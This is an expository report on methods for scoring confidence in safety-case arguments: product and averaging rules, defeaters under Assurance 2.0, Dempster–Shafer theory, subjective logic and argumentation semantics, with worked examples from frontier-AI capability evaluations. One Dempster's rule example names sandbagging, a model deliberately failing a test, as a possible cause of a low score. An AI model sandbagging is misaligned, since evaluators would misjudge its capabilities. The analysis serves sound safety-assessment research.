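Multiplying the doubts left by separate tests causes a larger error, relative to the remaining doubt, when the assessor has a high prior. Suppose an assessor starts at 90%, and two tests with independent errors each return a low score that is 4.75 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Either test alone would reduce the doubt to 2.3%. Bayes' rule gives a doubt of 0.49% after both tests, while multiplying the doubts gives 0.05%, because multiplying counts the 90% prior twice. The assessor can avoid this error by applying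 Bayes' rule to one test after the other.

Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim can cause the opposite error, making confidence in the main claim too low. In the software example, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% by the confidence that testing and static analysis really are diverse. If that confidence is 90%, the result is just under 90%. They take this to show that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak, but the result is below the 95% from testing alone, and running an additional analysis can't have made the software worse. If the two methods overlap completely, the assessor still has the 95% from testing. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim is right only when the main claim would have no support if the side-claim were false.

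### The cyber fragment again

Bloomfield and Rushby class detecting, revising and removing as cumulative, since each stage starts from the one before. They argue that the original definitions are already conditional, because the five days for revision run from detection and the one day for removal runs from when the safety claim becomes false. On that reading, 48%, 81% and 56% are the terms in the chain rule, so their product of 21.8% is exact and no longer relies on an assumption of independence.

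Multiplying the confidence in each sub-claim gives an exact result only if the assessor estimated each one on the supposition that the earlier stages succeed. I don't think the wording of the sub-claims is enough to establish this. "Within five days of detection" specifies when the five days begin, but the chain rule requires the assessor's confidence in the revision protocol given that monitoring detects every attack within a day. As Barrett and colleagues note, all three stages may depend on the same budget and staff, so a developer with excellent monitoring is probably better at the other stages too. If good monitoring would raise confidence in revision from 81% to 90%, and success at both stages would raise confidence in removal from 56% to 70%, the product becomes 0.48 × 0.90 × 0.70, or 30%.

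Even a correct product gives only a minimum for confidence in the claim about seven days, because the sub-claims guarantee that claim but it can also be true when one of them is false. For example, if detection took two days and revision only three, the sub-claim about detection would be false, but the model could still go offline in time. To find out how much confidence such cases add, an assessor would have to estimate how long each stage is likely to take and calculate the chance that the total stays within seven days.

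For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a graph without cycles that represents a joint probability distribution through conditional probabilities. Their example is a claim that software is correct because it passed its tests. The program and the standard for marking the tests come from the same specification, so a mistake there can affect both. An argument's diagram doesn't record dependencies like this one, so software can't build the network automatically from a safety case. Somebody who understands the system has to add them.

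### What a weighted average measures

The partitioned formula is the one that most needs testing, since developers often divide safety arguments by hazard. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from Hazard 1 alone, 30% from Hazard 2 alone, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards at once. Confidence in the three sub-claims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is:

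0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

They then multiply by 99% confidence in the side-claim that the three parts are separate and complete, which gives 89.6%.

If the claim is that the system is safe against all of these hazards, it is false if any one of the sub-claims is false. It therefore can't be more probable than the weakest sub-claim, which has 80%, so 90.5% is too high. If the three sub-claims are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 68.4%. Without assuming independence, that probability is at least 65% (the lower Fréchet bound).

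The average is the correct answer to a different question. Suppose the system will face exactly one situation, and the weights are the probabilities of each kind. By the law of total probability, the chance of a safe outcome is the probability of each kind of situation times the chance that the system handles it, summed over all kinds. This comes to 90.5%. It can be higher than 80% because the situation the system is least likely to handle will probably not arise.

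Most systems face more than one situation, though. If situations arise independently, and the system either always or never handles a given kind, the probability that it handles every situation it faces is 85.7% for two situations and 74.5% for ten. As the number grows, every kind of situation eventually occurs and the probability approaches 68.4%. The average therefore suits a claim about a single use but is too high for a claim about a whole deployment.

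Bloomfield and Rushby also allow the weights to stand for shares of risk, which could take severity into account. The 90.5% is then the share of the risk that the assessor expects the argument to have dealt with. A developer deciding where to put more effort might well want that figure. But it is no longer the probability that the claim is true, which is how they define confidence at the start of their report.

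Averaging confidence across sub-claims can give too high a figure when the top claim requires all of them to be true. The cyber template, for example, has separate branches for conventional and novel attacks. Suppose an assessor has 95% confidence in the conventional branch and 50% in the novel branch, and weights them 80% and 20%. The weighted average is 86%. But the top claim is that deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which is false if either kind of risk is unacceptable. If each branch is true only when its kind of risk is acceptable, confidence in the top claim can't exceed 50%.

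Assurance 2.0 rejects an argument unless assessors have accepted every sub-claim as true, so Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that a branch with 50% confidence would never reach the calculation. This check does rule out the worst cases, but their hazard example is supposed to have passed it, and the average there is still at least ten percentage points above the probability that all three sub-claims are true.

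*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rival scheme that avoids the problem by classifying these arguments differently. It also uses a calculation suited to each kind of step. When an argument divides a complex claim into parts, all the parts must hold. When it offers alternative routes to a claim, one successful route is enough. When several pieces of evidence bear on the same claim, the scheme pools them, with separate formulas for independent and dependent sources.

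Herd and colleagues use Subjective Logic, which splits an assessor's opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. An assessor with no evidence has an uncertainty of one, whereas an assessor with plenty of evenly balanced evidence has belief and disbelief of about a half each. If the opinions contain no uncertainty, the calculation for "all must hold" is the ordinary product of the beliefs in the sub-claims. In the hazard example it gives 68.4%, before any allowance for weakness in the step itself. This calculation suits a claim about all the hazards, but it still requires independence. They leave dependent evidence in these steps for future work.

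### Why a more detailed argument can score lower

Under the product rule and the sum of doubts, adding a claim lowers the result unless the assessor is certain of it. Barrett and colleagues observe that a more thorough safety case will therefore tend to score lower than a superficial one. A developer who wanted a high score would have a reason to leave claims out.

An assessor might give 90% confidence to one step of a safety case. If the developer replaces that step with five smaller ones that are together equivalent to it, the assessor might give each of them 97%. If the smaller steps are independent, the product is 86%. Nothing about the system has changed, and probability theory does not require confidence to fall when someone splits a claim into smaller ones. The assessor's two estimates are inconsistent. The assessor may have overlooked doubts that the longer version reveals, in which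 case 86% is the better figure, or may have been too cautious about the smaller steps, each of which would need about 97.9% to match the original. The lower score is a reason to compare the estimates, but not by itself a reason to prefer the shorter argument.

Each step in an argument can lower confidence in the top claim, even when the evidence is perfect. Herd and colleagues give a small example in which each inference has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when its premise holds. When they set belief in all the evidence to 1, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, because the evidence passes through up to three inferences and each adds a little uncertainty. With less complete evidence, belief in the top claim falls to 0.74. A score of 0.86 may therefore reflect the number of inferences more than any weakness in the tests.

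The product rule also lowers confidence when the added claim reports corroborating evidence, but for a different reason. Suppose a developer has 90% confidence from a set of tests that a model can't help a non-expert attack real infrastructure, and then runs an experiment with human novices that gives 80% confidence in the same claim. Multiplying the two gives 72%, as though the conclusion needed both studies to be right. Better estimates won't fix this, because the formula doesn't fit the argument.

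Barrett and colleagues discuss several remedies. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust a result by hand, for example by raising it when an argument takes many small, well-justified steps. This compensates for the penalty on detail, but two assessors may choose different adjustments, which makes their cases harder to compare. Barrett and colleagues want limits on such adjustments, or at least a written justification for each. They also describe a "confidence-building block", in which the developer argues that two sources of evidence work by different enough mechanisms to support a claim better together than separately. The formula for diverse sub-claims now quantifies this effect.

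Barrett and colleagues also suggest more flexible methods. A Bayesian network can give some sub-claims more influence than others, and can represent cases where any one of several sub-claims would probably be enough to support the claim above. Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them, which keeps ignorance separate from disbelief. Bloomfield and Rushby accept Bayesian networks for steps with complex dependencies. They reject Dempster–Shafer theory for combining confidence in sub-claims because they think it is plausible for weighing evidence but poorly suited to the logical reasoning that makes up the rest of a safety case.

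They also still see a use for the two older rules as warning signs. The product and the sum of doubts both give much lower confidence when one sub-claim is weak or when there are many sub-claims, so assessors can use them to find where to look more closely. Averages, by contrast, can hide one weak sub-claim among many strong ones, as the NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway showed with counterexamples. An assessor who uses an average can guard against this by reporting the Fréchet bounds beside it. In the hazard example, a reader who saw an average of 90.5% beside a 65% to 80% probability that all three sub-claims are true would know to ask about the part of the argument that covers both hazards together.

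## How much should an objection lower confidence?

The formulas for combining sub-claims assume that assessors have dealt with every objection, but assessors often have to judge a claim while critics are still disputing it. Assurance 2.0 counts the claim as unsupported until someone refutes the objection or shows that the remaining risk is negligible. Graded methods instead remove only part of the confidence in the claim while the objection is unresolved.

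### Withholding support

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives confirmation bias as a reason for the strict policy, since the people who check a safety case may overlook evidence against it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to search for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards.

When someone raises a defeater, the developer investigates whether it is correct. According to Barrett and colleagues, assessors can ignore the defeater from then on if the evidence refutes it, but the developer has to change the system or the argument if the evidence sustains it. A sustained defeater makes the claim it targets false if it states the exact opposite, and unsupported if it only gives a reason for doubt. Every claim above an unsupported one is also unsupported, and any confidence figures attached to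 those claims become meaningless.

The developer can also accept a defeater as a residual doubt, but only after showing that the risk is negligible. This is difficult for the claim that monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within a day, because accepting the doubt that monitoring might be too slow would require estimating how likely an attack is to go unnoticed and how much harm it would do. But the developer relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee novel attacks. Barrett and colleagues expect the same problem elsewhere in frontier AI, and suggest arguing that society could withstand or recover from such an attack. Without an argument like that, the claim could stay unsupported indefinitely.

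The strict policy also treats a claim as unsupported whether the objection to it is probably wrong or almost certainly right. Barrett and colleagues want developers to start by investigating the defeaters that are likely to be sustained, easy to settle and important for confidence in the top claim. To rank defeaters this way, a developer needs confidence figures for claims that the strict policy treats as unsupported.

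### An undercutting objection

Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model without the capability always fails a certain test. A capable model fails 10% of the time if elicitation was adequate, meaning that the evaluators tried hard enough to bring the capability out, and 90% of the time if it wasn't. Write q for the probability, before the test, that elicitation was inadequate, and assume that q is the same whether or not the model is capable. A capable model then fails with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. If the model fails the test, Bayes' rule gives:

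confidence = 0.5 / [0.5 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.8q)] = 1 / (1.1 + 0.8q)

| Chance that elicitation was inadequate | Confidence after the failed test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 91% |
| 5% | 88% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 100% | 53% |

The objection that elicitation may have been poor is an undercutting defeater. It weakens the failed test as evidence that the model lacks the capability, but it isn't evidence that the model has it. However strong the objection is, it therefore can't lower confidence that the model lacks the capability below the 50% prior. Even if a capable model were certain to fail the test, confidence would only return to 50%.

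*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests evaluating defeaters, or objections, to work out how much doubt they add to a claim. That amount depends on how confident the assessor would be if the objection were right. In this example, a 30% chance of poor elicitation lowers confidence by 16 percentage points, from 91% to 75%. Subtracting 30 points would give 61%, and multiplying 91% by 70% would give 64%. Both are too low, because an assessor who knew that elicitation was poor would still be 53% confident in the claim.

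It also matters whether the assessor estimates the chance of poor elicitation before or after seeing the result. A model is more likely to fail if elicitation was poor, so a failure raises an earlier estimate of 30% to 43%. If the 30% already allowed for the result, confidence would be 79%.

A follower of Assurance 2.0 could accept all these figures and still call the claim unsupported when elicitation was certainly poor, since 50 of the 53 points come from the prior. The policies conflict in the 30% case. There, the test still raises confidence by 25 points, compared with 41 if elicitation was certainly adequate. Under the strict policy, those 25 points don't count until someone settles the objection.

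### A rebutting objection

A rebutting objection can push confidence below the prior because it is evidence for the opposite claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong et al., 2024) gives the example of a father deciding whether a student is a safe enough driver to take his son to a football game. One testimonial praises the student's driving but mentions a minor accident missing from the official record. The accident rebuts the claim that the student has never had one. A licence from a different state would only weaken the link between the licence and the claim that the student is a safe enough driver for this trip.

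The earlier assessor, who is certain that elicitation was adequate, is 91% confident in the claim after the failed test. An outside team then reports that it got the model to demonstrate the capability. Suppose the team would report this 60% of the time if the model has the capability, and 2% of the time if it doesn't, because of grading mistakes. The odds on the claim fall from 10:1 to 1:3, so confidence falls to 25%. An assessor who had allowed a 30% chance of poor elicitation would fall from 75% to 9%. These figures assume that the report and the failed test are independent once we know whether the model has the capability.

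### Restoring confidence or raising it

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting an objection should only return the assessor's confidence to its level before the objection or raise it above that level. The elicitation example shows that the answer depends on whether the assessor had already allowed for the doubt.

An assessor who has never thought about elicitation might be 91% confident. A critic persuades them that there is a 30% chance elicitation was poor, and their confidence falls to 75%. If the evaluators then prove that elicitation was adequate, their confidence returns to 91%. A more careful assessor allows for the 30% chance from the beginning, so they are 75% confident both before and after the critic speaks. The same proof raises their confidence to 91% too.

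Refuting an objection should raise confidence only if the starting figure already allowed for that objection. In their expanded cyber template, Barrett and colleagues start with 60% confidence, given the evidence, that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. The defeater, or objection, is that novel attacks have gone undetected for many weeks in the past. They suppose that refuting it would raise the 60% to 85%, and so raise confidence in the whole seven-day claim from 17% to 25%. But they describe the 60% as a baseline that ignores defeaters, in which case refuting one should leave it unchanged.

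We can test whether it does. Confidence now should equal the average of the assessor's confidence if the defeater is refuted and if it is sustained, weighted by the chance of each. Barrett and colleagues use a hypothetical 75% chance that the defeater is sustained, so:

0.60 = 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × (confidence if sustained)

If the defeater is sustained, the assessor's confidence that monitoring catches every novel attack within a day comes to 52%. That seems far too high for someone who has accepted evidence that such attacks can go unnoticed for weeks. If accepting the evidence would reduce their confidence to 10%, their confidence now should be 29%. The figures are illustrative, but a developer could run the same check on real ones.

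An assessor who has fully allowed for a doubt can't expect an investigation to raise their confidence on average. After the failed test, the careful assessor sees a 57% chance an investigation will find elicitation adequate, which would raise their confidence to 91%, and a 43% chance it will find elicitation poor, which would lower it to 53%. The weighted average is 75%, which is their current confidence. If a developer is sure an external review will increase confidence in a safety case, either their current figure is too low or the review isn't a real test.

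Confidence can also rise when reviewers search for unknown flaws and find none. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that an argument has no fatal flaw, and the reviewers would find such a flaw 60% of the time if it existed. If they find nothing, confidence rises to 91%. If they would find it only 10% of the time, confidence rises to just 82%. Independent reviewers may be better at finding flaws because they have less reason to want the system to pass. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review that uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defence system.

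### Counting eliminated doubts

Eliminative argumentation bases confidence entirely on removing doubts. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein set it out in a 2015 report for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) summarise the notation in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*. The developer states a claim and, after the word "unless", lists each reason it might be false. The developer then offers evidence to eliminate each reason and lists doubts about that evidence after "but".

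*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a drone's battery has enough charge to complete a flight, which is open to doubt if the battery monitor is uncalibrated. The developer could eliminate that doubt with calibration records. A critic might answer that the records date from before a repair, and the developer would then need further evidence. A branch of the argument ends when the developer marks a doubt "Assumed OK" because its resolution is obvious, or when the remaining step is true by definition.

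Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein express confidence as a count, such as eight eliminated doubts out of ten identified. They call this a Baconian probability, but it doesn't mean that the claim is 80% likely to be true. With this method, nobody has to invent a probability for each doubt. The count also shows how much work remains, unlike a probability such as 75%.

The share of doubts resolved is a poor guide to how much confidence an argument deserves. Even if eight out of ten have been resolved, one of the remaining two might be fatal to the argument. If a reviewer discovers an eleventh doubt, the share falls to eight out of eleven, although the system hasn't changed. The total also depends on how assessors divide the doubts up. Gohar and colleagues sorted doubts, or "defeaters", from six published safety arguments into seven categories and found that the categories sometimes overlapped.

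A developer can also raise the count of refuted objections by adding ones that are easy to refute. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording each defeater's severity and the reasons for including or dismissing it. These records matter more now that language models can easily produce long lists of objections. In the Bayesian calculation, refuting an objection doesn't change the assessor's confidence if they already gave that objection no chance of being right.

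### Separating disbelief from ignorance

Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted when the evidence is thin. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate it with a noisy sensor pointed at a traffic light. An assessor might put 0.5 of their belief on red, 0.3 on "red or yellow" without dividing it between the two, and 0.2 on "any colour". These portions, called masses, must add up to one.

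Belief in a conclusion is the total mass on possibilities that guarantee it, so belief in "red or yellow" is 0.8. Plausibility is one minus belief in the opposite. Belief in yellow is zero, but its plausibility is 0.5 because only the mass on red rules it out.

An assessor judging a claim that a model lacks some capability might put 0.6 on "lacks it" and 0.1 on "has it", and leave 0.3 uncommitted. Belief in the claim is then 0.6 and its plausibility is 0.9. An undercutting objection should move mass from "lacks it" to the uncommitted part, while a rebutting objection should move mass to "has it".

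Combining sources is difficult when they conflict. Dempster's rule takes two independent sources and multiplies each mass (the share of belief a source gives to a set of possibilities) from one by each mass from the other. It assigns each product to the possibilities that both masses allow. If a pair has no possibilities in common, the rule discards its product. It then scales up the remaining products so that they total one.

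Dempster's rule for combining evidence can give complete certainty to an explanation that both of two reviewers thought very unlikely. For example, two reviewers might disagree about why a model failed a test. One assigns 0.99 to inability and 0.01 to a broken test environment, while the other assigns 0.99 to sandbagging and 0.01 to a broken environment. A broken environment is the only explanation that both allow, and multiplying their values for it gives 0.0001. The rule discards everything else and scales this up to 1. The mathematician Lotfi Zadeh made this problem famous with an example about two doctors' diagnoses.

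The inputs are partly at fault, because each reviewer gave the other's favoured explanation no chance. Suppose each instead moves 0.05 from their favoured explanation to the uncommitted part. Dempster's rule then gives 48% to inability, 48% to sandbagging and 1% to a broken environment, and leaves about 3% uncommitted. This result is much more reasonable, but it doesn't show that the rule discarded 90% of the original products as contradictory, so a developer who uses the rule should report that figure too. Ronald Yager's alternative rule adds the conflicting mass to the uncommitted part, so a serious disagreement appears as ignorance.

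### Opinions in subjective logic

In subjective logic, an opinion has a base rate as well as its belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The base rate is the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence. For r observations in favour and s against, the formulas are:

belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

The constant W sets how quickly uncertainty falls as observations accumulate, and is usually 2 for a true-or-false claim. The assessor turns an opinion into a single probability by multiplying the base rate by uncertainty, then adding belief.

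*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Kelly, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a system that detects traffic cones for a self-driving car. The detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. If it had found 23 cones and missed one, its success rate would have been similar, but the uncertainty would have been about 0.08.

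The tiny uncertainty reflects the number of cones, not how closely the test images resemble real roads, so Herd and colleagues add extra uncertainty by hand. The counts also don't directly give an opinion about a safety claim. With 2,440 cones and a detection rate of 95.7%, we can be almost certain that the true rate under the test conditions is above 90%, and almost certain that it isn't above 99%. But the formulas give a belief of 0.9558 whether the claim requires a rate above 90% or above 99%, because the opinion describes how often the detector finds a cone. Before using it as confidence in a safety claim, the developer needs a separate step that takes account of the rate the claim requires.

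Herd and colleagues represent an objection as an opinion that challenges another opinion. Their "refuting challenger" moves belief to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. This suits a rebutting objection, but an undercutting objection should move belief to uncertainty instead. The difference can be large. For example, an opinion with a belief of 0.80, a disbelief of 0.05, an uncertainty of 0.15 and a base rate of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 87.5%. Moving half the belief to disbelief lowers the probability to 47.5%, while moving the same amount to uncertainty lowers it to 67.5%.

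Their method also updates confidence while the car is running. Confidence rises gradually during periods without violations of a safety threshold and drops immediately after a violation. They deliberately depart from Bayesian updating so the system responds quickly to danger. This may be a sensible way to trigger a warning, but it makes the resulting number harder to interpret as confidence. A reader can't tell how much of a sudden drop comes from the strength of the evidence and how much from the decision to be cautious. A developer could separate the two by calculating confidence normally and setting a strict threshold for action.

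Herd and colleagues' separate scheme for whole safety arguments uses two opinions at each inference, one on how strongly the conclusion holds if the premise is true and one on how strongly it holds if the premise is false. An assessor can use the second to record the confidence that would remain if an objection turned out to be right, such as the 53% left after poor elicitation. The scheme also marks an assumption once the calculation has allowed for it, so that nobody lowers their confidence for the same doubt again higher up in the argument.

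### Using words instead of numbers

Diemert and Weber (2025) argue in *Certus* that precise numbers are hard for assessors to supply and easy for readers to misunderstand. If a safety case reports 0.93 confidence, for example, a reader may conclude that the system has a 7% chance of failing. The Dempster–Shafer methods they discuss also require four numbers for each lowest-level claim and at least three for each step. Certus is a small programming language in which assessors instead use terms such as "low", "high" and "very high".

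Each term stands for a fuzzy set, a range of confidence values that can belong to it fully or partly. In one illustration, values from 0.6 to 0.8 fully count as "high", while those from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 0.9 partly do. The assessor then writes rules for each step. For example, a rule might cap confidence at "high" when the only evidence is code inspection, however well the inspection went.

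Diemert and Weber treat a defeater as a negative premise that lowers confidence in the claim it attacks. Assessors can also grade their confidence in the defeater itself. "Low" confidence means that the defeater isn't very credible but they can't rule it out. In 2024, Diemert and three co-authors published twelve rules for including defeaters in quantitative methods. Users of the Certus program write their own formulas, so nobody can guarantee in advance that the formulas will follow these rules. Certus therefore checks each formula before calculating anything, much as a compiler checks code for errors.

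One of their formulas gives a claim at most "high" confidence when assessors discredit a single defeater, however thoroughly, unless the claim has other support. Similarly, in the elicitation example, proving that elicitation was adequate raises confidence only to 91%, and raising it further would require a better test or a higher prior.

Certus also has a built-in formula that averages support and objections. It scores the seven terms from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", and makes a defeater's score negative. Taken literally, a "certain" premise and a defeater with "zero" confidence would average 3, which is "medium". An objection that nobody believes would then lower confidence in the claim by three levels. The check against the twelve rules may exist to catch cases like this, but the example shows that an average is a bad default for handling objections.

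Using words instead of numbers still requires arbitrary choices. Diemert and Weber count 0.6 as fully "high" in their illustration, but as "medium" when they convert an earlier Bayesian example about a car's cruise control. They tested Certus on only one part of the cruise-control safety case, and say further studies are needed to show whether practitioners can use it and trust its results.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's case against graded objections

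Bloomfield and Rushby object to using Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic to check whether an argument is logically sound, deal with objections and measure the argument's strength all at once. They prefer to complete the first two tasks before calculating anything. By then, the safety case contains only positive arguments and residual doubts that the assessors have explicitly accepted. They also point out that researchers have questioned Dempster's rule and proposed many replacements without agreeing on one.

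The NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway are most concerned that a large amount of support can outweigh one piece of damaging evidence, and they constructed examples in which this happened. Assurance 2.0 prevents this by requiring the developer to resolve the damaging evidence before anyone calculates confidence.

Supporters of graded methods can reply that outweighing is sometimes right. In the earlier example, the outside team's report favoured the opposite claim by 30 to 1. Five new, independent tests that each favour the original claim by 2 to 1 would together favour it by 32 to 1, so the assessor should return to about where they were before the report. The examples are troubling when the damaging evidence concerns a sub-claim that must be true for the top claim to hold. Assessors who use graded methods can avoid the problem by using a formula that requires every sub-claim to be true.

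The strict policy also requires graded judgements. If there is still a 5% chance that elicitation was poor, someone has to decide whether the objection is refuted, acceptable as a residual doubt or still open. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, assessors must then judge how confident they are that each residual doubt poses only negligible risk. A developer who wrongly declares an objection refuted when it has a 30% chance of being right will report 91% confidence instead of 75%, and the reported figure will no longer reflect the doubt.

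Graded methods make it easier to leave an objection unexamined when someone ought to investigate it. A developer can give every awkward objection a 5% chance of being right, subtract a few points from their overall confidence and carry on. The strict policy at least requires them to argue against each one. If that argument leaves some doubt, the developer can publish the estimated chance that the objection is right and the confidence that would remain if it were. Critics could then challenge either figure, whichever policy the developer had followed.

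## How are networks of supporting and attacking arguments scored?

Under Assurance 2.0, assessors can ignore a defeater once evidence has refuted it, and the claim it threatened regains its support. Formal argumentation extends this idea to networks in which objections can also face objections. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) set out the theory that most later work builds on.

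### Attack and reinstatement

A Dung framework is a set of arguments together with a list of which ones attack which. The content of the arguments plays no part in the calculation, so whether an argument is acceptable depends only on its place in the network. Take three arguments about a model that scored badly on a hacking test:

- A: The low score shows that the model can't find vulnerabilities.
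- B: The evaluators prompted the model badly, so the score shows very little.
- C: An audit of the prompts found nothing wrong with them.

Suppose argument C attacks argument B, and B attacks argument A. Nothing attacks C, so we accept it. We then reject B, because an accepted argument attacks it. A's only attacker has now been rejected, so we accept A, and we say that C reinstates A. Without C, we would have accepted B and rejected A.

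In a network without cycles, working outwards from the unattacked arguments determines whether to accept each argument. If two arguments attack each other, there may be several sets of arguments, called extensions, that someone could consistently accept. An argument is sceptically acceptable if it belongs to every extension, and credulously acceptable if it belongs to at least one. A developer who has to prove that a system is safe should presumably meet the sceptical standard.

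As under the strict policy on defeaters, an unanswered objection defeats its target however weak the objection is.

### Adding support and scores

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, extends Dung's network by letting arguments support each other as well as attack, and by giving each argument a base score between 0 and 1. The base score is the argument's strength before considering the other arguments. A gradual semantics is a rule that calculates final strengths from the base scores and the graph.

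In *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018) showed that the scoring rules then in the literature all work in two steps. An aggregation function combines the strengths of an argument's supporters and attackers into one number, and an influence function uses that number to adjust the argument's base score. If the graph has no cycles, the arguments can be scored in a single pass, starting with those with no supporters or attackers. If it has cycles, the scores must be updated repeatedly, and sometimes they never settle.

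In the formulas below, b is the base score, s₁ to sₙ are the final strengths of the supporters, and a₁ to aₘ are those of the attackers. DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago and colleagues published in 2016, aggregates by multiplying:

d = (1 − a₁) × … × (1 − aₘ) − (1 − s₁) × … × (1 − sₙ)

final strength = b + (1 − b) × d if d is positive, and b + b × d otherwise

If there are no attackers or no supporters, the corresponding product is 1. The Euler-based semantics and the quadratic energy model both add instead:

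t = (s₁ + … + sₙ) − (a₁ + … + aₘ)

The Euler-based semantics then gives:

final strength = 1 − (1 − b²) / (1 + b × eᵗ)

The quadratic energy model first calculates h = t² / (1 + t²), and then:

final strength = b + (1 − b) × h if t is positive, and b − b × h otherwise

Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, one supporter at 0.8 and one attacker at 0.6. In DF-QuAD, d is 0.4 − 0.2, or 0.2, so the claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. In the other two rules, t is 0.8 − 0.6, which is also 0.2. The Euler-based semantics gives a final score of 1 − 0.75 / 1.611, or about 0.53. In the quadratic energy model, h is 0.04 / 1.04, or 0.038, so the claim ends at about 0.52.

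Here the rules at least agree that the claim should rise. They can disagree far more than this:

| Base score | Supporters | Attackers | DF-QuAD | Euler-based | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | three at 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | none | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | none | two at 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 100 at 1 | 102 at 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

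In the second row, one strong supporting argument outweighs three middling objections under DF-QuAD but not under the other two rules. In the third, a strong objection to a strong claim removes almost all, almost none or half of the claim's strength, depending on the rule. Readers can therefore learn very little from a final strength unless the assessor names the rule used to calculate it.

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, using an example about AI and jobs. The claim in their example starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.41 under the Euler-based semantics and 0.37 under quadratic energy. They also report 0.62 for a fourth rule, modelled on neural networks, which would make it the only one of the four to raise the claim's score. That figure seems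 to be a mistake, since their printed formula for the rule gives 0.35. The second row of the table is a better example of rules that disagree about direction.

### Principles for choosing a rule

Researchers compare rules by listing principles that a good rule should satisfy. Balance means that any move away from the base score should reflect a difference between support and attack. Alfano and colleagues cover this with several principles. Two arguments with the same base score and equally strong supporters and attackers should end up equally strong. Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025) call this relative balance in *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*. An argument with more attack than support should end below its base score, and one with more support should end above it.

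DF-QuAD fails the requirement about attack. Once a claim has an attacker and a supporter that are both at full strength, both products are zero and the claim stays at its base score, however many attackers are added, as the last row of the table shows. This is dangerous in a safety case because one supporting argument carelessly scored at 1 can stop every objection from pushing the claim below its base score.

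Monotonicity is the principle that adding a supporter, removing an attacker or raising the base score should never make an argument weaker. Alfano and colleagues mark DF-QuAD as failing this too. But their wording only requires an argument with these advantages to be at least as strong as one without them, and DF-QuAD meets that condition. It fails a stricter version in which every extra attacker must weaken the argument.

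Duality requires attack and support to have mirror-image effects. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, shows that DF-QuAD and quadratic energy satisfy it and that the Euler-based semantics doesn't. Under the Euler-based semantics, a supporter with strength 0.8 raises a claim from 0.50 to 0.65, while an attacker with strength 0.8 lowers it only to 0.39. This is the opposite of what someone assessing a safety case might well want, which is for objections to count for more than support because the developer has the burden of proof.

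Under the Euler-based semantics, a claim's score also can never fall below the square of its base score, so a claim that starts at 0.9 will stay above 0.81 however strong the attacks on it are. Potyka calls a rule open-minded if enough evidence can bring a claim's strength arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. He counts DF-QuAD as open-minded, while Alfano and colleagues do not. They may disagree because the answer depends on whether the claim also has supporters. Attackers alone can reduce a DF-QuAD score to zero, but if the claim also has a supporter with a score of 1, no number of attackers can bring it below its base score.

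Mossakowski and Neuhaus doubt that everyone will agree on one rule, because some principles express philosophical intuitions or suit only some uses. For a safety case, the floor in the Euler-based semantics seems reason enough to reject that semantics. The choice between DF-QuAD and quadratic energy depends more on what the attacks mean. If an attacker with a score of 1 is a proof that the claim is false, the claim's score should fall to zero, as it does under DF-QuAD. If the attacker is a sound consideration that leaves some doubt about whether the claim is false, a fall to half the base score, as under quadratic energy, may be more reasonable.

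### What the double-ReLU semantics repairs

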